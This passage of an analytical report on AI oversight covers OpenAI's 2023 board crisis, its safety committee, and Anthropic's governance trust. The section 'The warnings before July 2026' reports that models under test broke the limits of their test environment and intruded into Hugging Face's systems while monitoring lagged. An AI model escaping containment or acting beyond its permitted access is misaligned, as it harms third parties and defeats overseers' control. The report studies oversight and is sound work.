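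The channel resembles the one at WorldCom, where the head of internal audit took her findings to the audit committee without the chief financial officer's knowledge. But she had found billions of dollars misclassified in the accounts, which anyone with access could check. OpenAI's outside directors had a colleague's account of private conversations. That account may well have been accurate. Sutskever testified while holding a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, so he had a financial reason not to damage its chief executive, though he also runs a rival company. But the directors could not show other people that the account was accurate.

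### Friday to Tuesday

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). They announced the dismissal on Friday, writing that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work (quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*). They gave no example. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned as president that day.

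Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Over the weekend, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that destroying the company would be contrary to its mission. Toner replied, as Sutskever remembered it, that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. The directors also heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been an "evil coup". The board briefly discussed a merger in which Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed it, and the talks soon ended because of what he called practical obstacles.

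Murati's complaints had helped to start the process, and the directors had put her in charge. But she pressed them for a fuller justification and said she wanted Altman to stay, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and didn't realise that "she was the wind". Toner also testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her staff that her conversations with the board had been a significant factor in the dismissal.

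In a second statement on Sunday, the directors called their decision "the only path" to defending OpenAI's mission and again said that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their supervision of the company. That night they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. At about 2:30 a.m., Murati texted Altman that things were "very bad".

Microsoft soon announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI unit, and it offered jobs to every OpenAI employee. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal four days earlier, also signed. He later testified that he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed.

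On Tuesday 21 November, the board agreed to rehire Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined as a member. Microsoft got a non-voting observer on the board. In a message to staff published by OpenAI, Altman said the company had not lost a single employee or customer.

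The old directors' defeat was only partial. Neither Altman nor Brockman returned to the board immediately, and the new directors promised an independent review of what had happened.

### What the law firm found

Taylor and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings. According to this summary:

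- a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to the dismissal;
- concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, finances, or statements to investors and customers did not;
- the board's Friday statement accurately described its decision and reasons;
- the directors acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond;
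- they had the right to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The last finding doesn't imply that the removal was unwarranted, although Good Morning America paraphrased it that way. A board may have good grounds for dismissing somebody without being obliged to do so, and the summary put the decision within the directors' "broad discretion". Taylor also told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024).

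The finding about safety fits better with Toner's account than it first seems to. She said the directors could not rely on what Altman told them, including about safety checks. She did not say they had dismissed him because a particular model was dangerous. A loss of trust can matter a great deal for safety even if no known product defect caused it.

The review probably gives a fair outline of events, since some of its findings are uncomfortable for each side. But the committee that commissioned it owed its position to the settlement that brought Altman back, and OpenAI did not publish the full report. Outsiders therefore can't see which of the directors' accusations WilmerHale checked or what it concluded about them. Zilis testified that this secrecy troubled her more than anything else about the aftermath. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence.

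Altman rejoined the board when the review ended. OpenAI also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, created new board committees and opened an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. A hotline would have given the old directors another way to hear from staff, but it would not have required management to tell them about product launches.

### What the jury decided

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers could have disagreed, but she accepted its finding and dismissed the case. The jurors had to decide the time limit first, so they never reached the merits, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*.

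Musk had accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by abandoning OpenAI's founding mission and of unjustly enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations had come with no conditions, that he had supported creating a for-profit arm, and that he was trying to hurt a competitor. The verdict did not resolve whether anyone had breached a trust.

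The verdict also left open whether Altman had misled his directors, which was not one of Musk's claims. Musk's lawyers used the events of 2023 to attack Altman's credibility and to argue that OpenAI had neglected its mission. Even a verdict for Musk would not necessarily have settled whether McCauley and Toner were right.

The judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding about timing. Musk's lawyer promised an appeal. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge thought the appeal might be difficult because the date by which Musk should have sued depended on questions of fact.

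### Why the dismissal did not last

The board had the right to dismiss Altman, as the law firm later confirmed, and nobody overruled it. But it could not make anyone work at OpenAI. California law generally prevents employers from stopping staff who want to join a competitor, so even a stronger charter could not have kept the researchers. Microsoft also supplied much of the money and computing power. Zilis recalled its chief executive, Satya Nadella, saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them".

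Microsoft's offer let employees leave together and keep working under Altman if the directors refused to reverse their decision. Their departure would have left the directors in control of an almost empty company. Without the offer, employees who disliked the decision would have had to look for jobs one by one, and many would probably have stayed. Even a director willing to see OpenAI destroyed for the sake of its mission had little reason to hold out, because the same people would have built the same technology at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could dismiss anyone.

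The explanation based on the consequences of punishment therefore fits the board's retreat best. It fits the decision to dismiss Altman less well, because the directors discovered those consequences only afterwards. In Bachrach and Baratz's example, the general escapes punishment because the president can see beforehand what punishing him would involve.

Poor information contributed in several ways. If the directors' testimony is accurate, they had long known too little about the company. They also knew too little about how its staff and its largest investor would react, and they had little evidence they could show to anyone else. Toner conceded that Altman could offer an innocent explanation for each episode. A pattern of small evasions may convince people who have sat through years of board meetings, but it is hard to explain in a short public statement.

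A better-documented case against Altman might still have failed, because people could want him back without believing he had been honest. Murati had supplied much of the evidence and told Altman that the directors had taken her through all their reasons, yet she still wanted him to return. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed the employees' letter because she feared that staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. According to Quartz, Toner said employees also signed out of fear that Altman would retaliate against critics. Many employees also owned shares that would lose value if the company collapsed.

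An example shows why evidence might have mattered on Friday and not on Monday. Suppose an employee values a job at Microsoft at 6, and staying at an OpenAI without Altman at 10 if the company survives and 0 if it collapses. The board then publishes evidence that persuades her to raise the 10 to 12.

| | Chance that OpenAI survives | Value of staying, without the evidence | Value of staying, with the evidence |
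|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 55% | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| Monday | 20% | 2.0 | 2.4 |

On Friday, the evidence raises the value of staying from just below 6 to just above it, so the employee stays. By Monday, hundreds of her colleagues are ready to leave, and she would go to Microsoft even if she fully believed the board's case. The numbers are invented, but employees' decisions clearly depended on one another. If enough of them had stayed on the first day, the rest would have had less reason to leave.

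The directors would have had to prepare earlier to make a strong case on Friday, but their dependence on Altman's staff made this difficult. They could not interview witnesses or sound out Microsoft without a serious risk that Altman would hear of it. Sutskever blamed the rush on the board's inexperience, but the need for secrecy also gave the board a reason to hurry. Clinical trial monitors seldom face this problem, because they receive the data first and can look into a worrying result without alerting the sponsor.

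Suspending Altman while an outside law firm investigated might have worked better. Enron's directors put their chief financial officer on leave the day after he admitted what he had earned. A suspension would have given Altman a chance to reply and employees a reason to wait for the findings. It might also have set off the same revolt, since Altman could have called it a coup too. But WilmerHale needed three months for its review, much longer than the old board gave itself.

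The reversal also weakened later boards' threat to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's directors kept the right to do so, but everyone involved had seen employees and an investor undo a dismissal within five days. To make the threat credible again, a board needs evidence it can publish, and probably some assurance beforehand that enough staff would stay.

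## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee since 2024

Since September 2024, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has had the power to delay the release of a model. This is a milder sanction than dismissing the chief executive, which is too drastic a response to one unsafe product. A delay may annoy employees and investors, but it gives them little reason to leave.

### From advice to a veto

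OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, six months after Altman's return. Its members were four directors and five employees (OpenAI, 2024). The directors were Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman (a former general counsel of Sony) and Altman. The employees included the chief scientist and the head of security. Six of the nine members therefore worked for the company whose safeguards they were reviewing, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Inside knowledge was useful for its first task, a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes, but the committee could hardly act as a check on Altman while he sat on it.

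In September 2024, after the review, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced an "independent Board oversight committee" chaired by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman ten months earlier, stayed on, as did Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June. Altman and the employees left the committee, and a spokesperson declined to comment on Altman's departure, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

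The committee changed again when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 commitments. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, compared these commitments with OpenAI's publicly known conduct. Under the agreement with California, the committee belongs to the nonprofit and can require the company to reduce risks, if necessary by halting a release. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

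| Date | Members | Formal power | Sources of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Altman, three other directors and five employees | Recommendations to the full board | Its own members and outside advisers |
| September 2024 | Four directors from outside the company | Delaying a release, with the full board | Briefings from company leaders, regular reports, contact with safety staff |
| October 2025 | Four directors, all but the chair also on the company's board | Requiring risk reductions, including halting a release | The chair can also attend company board meetings and see the board's safety information |

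Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). The agreements probably mattered mainly because they made those powers harder to take away. Google and DeepMind could close the boards they had created, but OpenAI would have to break or renegotiate an agreement with a state attorney general to remove the committee's powers.

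The scope of the committee's powers is less clear. Its right to approve company actions depends on a contract that OpenAI had not published by September 2026, and the company had not explained which decisions count as "safety and security". Not For Private Gain wants to know, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The committee may never review such a contract if the company treats it as ordinary business.

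### Where the committee comes in

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, a Safety Advisory Group of employees first assesses whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. The group advises OpenAI's leaders, who decide what to do. For major releases, the leaders brief the committee on the results of the safety evaluations.

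By the time of that briefing, employees have chosen and run the tests and interpreted the results, and managers have a product they want to launch. If the tests seldom catch a dangerous model, the committee can receive honest results and still learn too little, like the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example. Kolter's expertise helps because he is more likely than most directors to recognise a weak test and ask for a better one.

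The committee has sources of information besides briefings. OpenAI promised it regular contact with the safety and security teams. Since the restructuring, Kolter has also had "full observation rights" at meetings of the company's board, and access to the information that board gets about safety decisions. But this lets him see only what managers choose to send the board, and Boeing's board, for example, heard mostly good news about the 737 MAX.

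The members' limited time also constrains their oversight. All of them are part-time, and Kolter runs a university department, while OpenAI trains and tests new models throughout the year.

### Two requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026, which Not For Private Gain quotes from the transcript. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model, and that on many other occasions its requests for information or more data before its final review had also delayed the model. He said the company had not pushed back. Six months earlier, he had refused to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

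Kolter testified about his own committee, in a trial where OpenAI had a strong incentive to show that its safety oversight worked. But he was under oath, and his claim of exactly two formal requests is modest enough to be believable.

The coalition could find no public account of when or why the committee had asked for these delays, so outsiders can't tell a two-day wait for a missing table from a three-month halt over a dangerous capability. It's also unclear what would have happened if the company had refused. The agreement lets the committee require a halt, but Kolter spoke of requests, and requests that met no resistance don't show whether the committee could have enforced them.

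Delays caused by questions may matter more than formal ones. If a model can't be released until the committee finishes its review, an unanswered question holds up the launch without anyone having to accuse the company of anything, so managers have a good reason to answer quickly and fully. Aghion and Tirole described this use of a veto. Formal power seems to have improved the flow of information here, which neither of the two main explanations of failed oversight would predict on its own.

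The lack of pushback is harder to interpret. OpenAI may accept the committee's authority, or the committee may ask only for delays it expects the company to tolerate, since the rule of anticipated reactions applies to overseers as well as to the people they oversee.

### The warnings before July 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

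The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The committee's remit covers how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, so it included the tests. But the briefings OpenAI had described were about major releases, and none was planned for this model. The committee's strongest power was therefore of little use unless somebody told the committee about the problem separately.

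Employees had noticed several warning signs:

- Months before the incident, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time. The *New York Times* reported this in September after seeing the messages, in a passage quoted by Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.
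- In late May, an internal team saw models breaking the limits of their test environment.
- On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required".
- On 5 July, after an outage that the models had caused, the company opened a security incident. It made repairs and resumed the tests within days.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own models were responsible and said so publicly the next day. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that by 24 July an OpenAI spokesperson was describing a review with "oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". When Not For Private Gain wrote in September, it did not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures.

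The committee's four part-time directors probably did not hear about the May observations at the time. OpenAI acknowledged that even the leaders handling the incident of 5 July did not know about them, or did not grasp what they meant. The committee would then have lacked information, but not necessarily because managers were dishonest, since they can't report a danger they have not recognised.

Top executives did receive the two employees' emails, which complained that the release schedule was taking priority over monitoring. The committee exists to settle this kind of conflict. The executives may have thought the concern exaggerated, and companies that test software get many warnings that come to nothing. But if the committee's members had seen the emails, they could have asked, before agreeing to the next release, how OpenAI was monitoring its tests.

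None of the published accounts describes the committee objecting and being overruled. If it did not know, this case closely fits the information explanation. If it knew in June and let the tests continue, more information would not have helped, because the problem was its judgement or willingness to act.

OpenAI has since changed its procedures and promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. These rules should get warnings to managers sooner. The announcement does not mention the committee, so it is unclear when a serious alert must go to the directors.

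The company also showed that it could stop development. It paused two weeks of training on models meant for release and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It restarted that run on 28 August. Knowing whether the committee demanded the pause, or had to approve the restart, would reveal more about its real authority than the wording of the agreement does.

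### No known staff, and mostly the same directors

When California's agreement came out in 2025, Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode told the Associated Press he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if Kolter's committee could hire staff. Ten months later, Calvin co-signed Not For Private Gain's report, which found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the nonprofit had hired people to give away money. A contract requires the company to supply the nonprofit with the people and resources it reasonably needs, but the contract is not public.

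The coalition also quotes Taylor, who chairs both boards. When asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The coalition takes this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders have forgotten the nonprofit's oversight role. This reading may be unfair to Taylor, since the question was about research, though he could have mentioned the committee and apparently did not.

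A rough example shows why staff would matter. Suppose a worrying result has to pass from the team running a test to the security staff, then to the Safety Advisory Group, then to company leaders and finally to the committee. If people at each stage pass on 70% of the serious warnings, the committee receives 0.7⁴ ≈ 24% of them. A committee staff member with direct access to the company's incident records would bypass most of these stages. This person would also have to sort through many false alarms, which is partly why the stages exist, but part-time directors cannot do this work themselves.

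The coalition's other main complaint is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. In September, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who was not also a director of the company. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who had joined both boards in July, run companies that are OpenAI customers. Directors who sit on both boards have to supervise decisions they helped to make. The coalition does not discuss one advantage of the overlap, which is that three of the committee's four members hear whatever the company's board hears. A fully separate committee would be more independent but might know less, the trade-off that Adams and Ferreira described.

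The agreement required OpenAI to have, by late October 2026, at least one more director who served only on the nonprofit's board. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who will observe the company's board without a vote and also join the committee. He led OpenAI's alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue what people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and then founded a research organisation in the same field, so he is well placed to know which questions to ask about a safety test.

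Christiano's appointment addresses the complaint about overlapping boards better than the one about staff, because he also works as an adviser at the US government's AI testing centre. To avoid a conflict of interest, he will stay out of all the centre's model evaluations and all its work on OpenAI. The centre, which was already short of money and leadership, therefore loses his help in those areas.

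OpenAI must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards its mission. It had not published the first by September, about a month before the deadline. The coalition asked for the report to cover how the committee learned of safety incidents, what it did about them, and how much money, staff and access to OpenAI's technology it has. The agreement requires only that the report demonstrate progress, so OpenAI could comply without including any of this.

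### Seven days out of 71

OpenAI also asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate the incident. They published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The investigators had six days on site, and OpenAI had the right to remove non-public material from what they published. OpenAI arranged conversations with staff, supplied about 1,300 transcripts of the models' activity, including their reasoning, and provided more data when the investigators asked for it.

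This was more access than most bodies in earlier sections received. New York's task force waited almost 11 months for officials to show it a single algorithm. METR and Redwood used the raw transcripts to correct a common press account of the models' motives, which they could hardly have done from a company summary. METR said the arrangement set "an excellent precedent". It had a reason to be polite because it hopes for similar access in future, but the quality of the report supports the praise.

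The dates were a more serious restriction than they look. OpenAI traces the trouble back to 12 May and disclosed it on 21 July, a period of 71 days. The investigation covered seven of them, or about 10%. Those seven days included most of what the models did to Hugging Face, but they left out:

- the team's observations in late May;
- the advice of 27 June not to stop the tests;
- the security response of 5 July;
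- most of the week that OpenAI took to discover what had happened.

METR and Redwood could therefore examine the models' behaviour closely, but the company's behaviour was mostly outside their scope. For those weeks, the public depends on leaks and on OpenAI's account, which is fairly frank about the company's mistakes.

A company that picks the dates of an investigation controls the investigation's agenda, whatever its motive. There is an innocent explanation for the narrow scope here. The investigators were studying why the models misbehaved, and the worst misbehavior happened in that week. The narrow scope also let them publish about five weeks after the disclosure, while a review of everything since May could have taken months.

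An outside report can also affect what others see. Greg Casar, a Texas congressman, had asked OpenAI for logs of the incidents. In a follow-up letter published by his office, he complained that the company had not released them and had instead pointed him to several published accounts, including METR and Redwood's work. OpenAI may have had good security reasons for keeping the logs private, but it answered a broad question partly by citing an investigation whose scope it had narrowed.

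### The October dismissals

About five weeks after the reports came out, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company. Mikita Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the incident, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publish details or link the dismissals to METR.

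Korbak gave a different account, saying OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted by Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Balesni believed the company had punished all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Wang said she was told she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove it.

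Korbak's case has a great deal to do with outside reviewers, while Wang's seems to have little to do with them, at least going by the reason she reports. Korbak's account and OpenAI's could both be true. A technical contact has to decide many times a day what an outside investigator may see, and could break a rule on sensitive information knowingly or while trying to do the job well. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in such rules, because no company will open its records to outsiders if its own staff ignore the agreed limits.

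But outside investigators can request only the data they know about, and they often learn what exists from people like Korbak. If his successor isn't sure which conversations are safe to have, they will naturally volunteer less. The next investigators might then get everything they ask for and still learn less than METR did. This could happen even if OpenAI was right to dismiss him, as long as other employees don't know what he did wrong.

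On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They said the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak, and they worried that the company might use the affair to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access. The letter gave OpenAI's overseers an account that had not passed through the company's managers, but they received it only after the three had lost their jobs.

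### Assessors inside the company

OpenAI continued to work with METR. In November, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The published protocols have sections on scope, disputes, discussions with employees and publication. Clear written rules on what employees may discuss could protect a future contact as well as OpenAI's secrets.

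Many safety researchers were disappointed. In September, Altman had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, after Anthropic made a similar pledge, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but agreed that the terms did not meet Altman's promise.

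Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay, compared with six days for the July investigation. Transluce's staff will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating in its models. This partly addresses the problem of a company choosing its own tests, because the assessors will study how well those tests work as well as their results. Transluce also published in advance what it plans to examine, what it expects to publish and the conditions its staff will work under, so readers can compare the final report with that plan to see whether anything is missing.

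## Anthropic: a trust that appoints directors and an evaluator that sees the data

OpenAI's safety committee is supposed to have both the power to halt a release and the information to know when. Anthropic has split power and information between two bodies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints most of the company's directors but has few known rights to information. The evaluator METR, which also worked briefly at OpenAI, studied Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks in 2026 but has no power to stop anything.

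### Who chooses the trustees and the directors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit. But Anthropic thought this was not enough, because directors are still directly accountable only to shareholders. It therefore announced the trust in 2023, with room for five trustees who have no financial stake in the company.

The founders were involved in selecting the first trustees, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Existing trustees now select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", as Anthropic puts it. In late October 2026 the trust had four members and an empty seat. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists them as:

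- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs a global health charity;
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined that month.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems fair, though choosing directors takes more judgement about people than knowledge of machine learning. Trustees who cannot assess a safety test will need someone to explain it.

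The trust's power grew in stages. At first it could elect one of five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The board now has seven seats, and the trust fills four. It appointed Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. It later appointed Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. Anthropic announced that Narasimhan's appointment gave the trust's appointees a majority.

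The trust's appointees soon lost their majority, because Kreps resigned in May 2026 and the trust had not replaced him by late October. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong writer loops (2026), reports that under the company's certificate of incorporation, as it stood before the stock market listing, the chief executive breaks a tied board vote unless he has a conflict of interest. The trust's four appointees could outvote the other three directors when all seven seats were filled, but with Kreps's seat empty, a vote between the two groups would tie three to three, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would decide it.

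This may not have mattered in practice, since boards seldom split this way and a director does not have to vote as the trust would like. Good candidates for such a seat are also hard to find. But the trust's majority lapsed without anyone having to take it away, because the trustees had not made an appointment.

### One seat that employees can decide

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed for the listing, a single special share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds this share. Public shareholders divide the other 49.9%, so they cannot outvote the founders on these matters.

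The trust keeps its four seats, one of which is for a "designated" director. When the trust chooses this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to a vote of employees. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 described this in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), summarising a TechCrunch report.

| Seats | Who chooses | Who can object |
|---|---|---|
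| 3 | The trust | Nobody named in the published accounts |
| 1 (designated) | The trust | The nominating committee, and then employees decide |
| 3 | Shareholders, with 50.1% of votes held by the founders | Public shareholders, who will always be outvoted if the founders agree |

The trust can therefore be sure of three of the seven seats and needs the fourth for a majority. If the committee and the employees both oppose its choice for that seat, the trust has to find someone they will accept. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

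The nominating committee is also less independent than it would be at most listed companies. Nasdaq requires independent directors to handle nominations, but exempts companies controlled by a single shareholder. Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board. The company has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, according to the Reuters story in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust's power over the board thus legally allows a senior manager to help review the trust's own choice.

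The employee vote could help avoid a crisis like OpenAI's in 2023, when staff had no formal say in Sam Altman's dismissal and so threatened to leave. At Anthropic, a trust that wanted to change the board's direction would have to find out what employees thought before a dispute got that far. But most employees own shares or hope to, and they work for the managers whom the directors supervise. If the trust tried to install a director who favoured slowing the company down, employees would be voting partly on the value of their own savings.

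According to loops, converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one requires the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. But when Anthropic introduced the trust, it described failsafe provisions that would let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' agreement.

The founders' share lapses if fewer than three of the seven remain in their company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. If the founders cannot agree, their share follows the split among public shareholders. The trust could therefore become more powerful over several decades without any amendment.

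### What the trustees have a right to know

Anthropic must give the trust advance notice of certain major actions. The known examples are transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. This notice is useful because the trustees could ask the directors they appointed to oppose the plan, and could replace them if they refused. But the trustees would not learn from it about an alarming test result on a model that the company meant to keep and sell access to.

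Releases are far more frequent than transfers. According to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, the trust can stop company decisions. The other accounts describe an indirect power, exercised through the directors. Even the directors may have no automatic say over a release. Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board.

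Anthropic's 2024 safety policy was clearer about this. It left the decision to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of applying the policy. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence behind it with the board and the trust. The trustees were therefore entitled to know about a release beforehand but not to block it. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes further changes to governance and review.

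In early October, neither the agreement that governs the trust nor a voting agreement it appears to have signed was public, which loops criticised. These documents could entitle the trustees to regular safety reports, or oblige them to support particular directors. Outsiders also don't know whether the trustees have ever asked for a release to be delayed, so they can't answer the most revealing of the four questions about any oversight body, which is what happened when it disagreed.

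The trust might also get information from the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board. In October the committee's members were Narasimhan and Liddell, and the trust had appointed both. Directors who see safety reports could alert the trustees, although they also have duties of confidentiality to the company. But both are part-time directors with large responsibilities elsewhere, and managers presumably write most of what they read.

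### Eleven weeks inside

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This matters because a company whose models help build their successors could advance faster than anyone can check its safeguards. The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

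*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got better access than it had expected. METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received permission to try unreleased models itself. Its position was much like that of a company's auditor, who works from the records and can question staff.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that somebody can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

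Part of the evidence came from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR's calculations gave several answers:

- Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).
- Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.
- Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

The confidence interval is too narrow because it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. A slow period before late 2025 might also make the later rise look steeper than it was. METR thought the figure of 1.4 might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

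METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but called this judgement substantially uncertain. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight. An engineer who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for a training run, and the experiment may fail.

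The internal data affected the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the old rate. An outsider who saw only released models could still argue this. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, which can be well before the public hears of it, if the public ever does.

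### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Mowshowitz noted that METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration was among the missing parts.

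Anthropic said it removed the confidential details because they might speed up its competitors' work. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, gave the same reason and added that the details were commercially sensitive. He acknowledged that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

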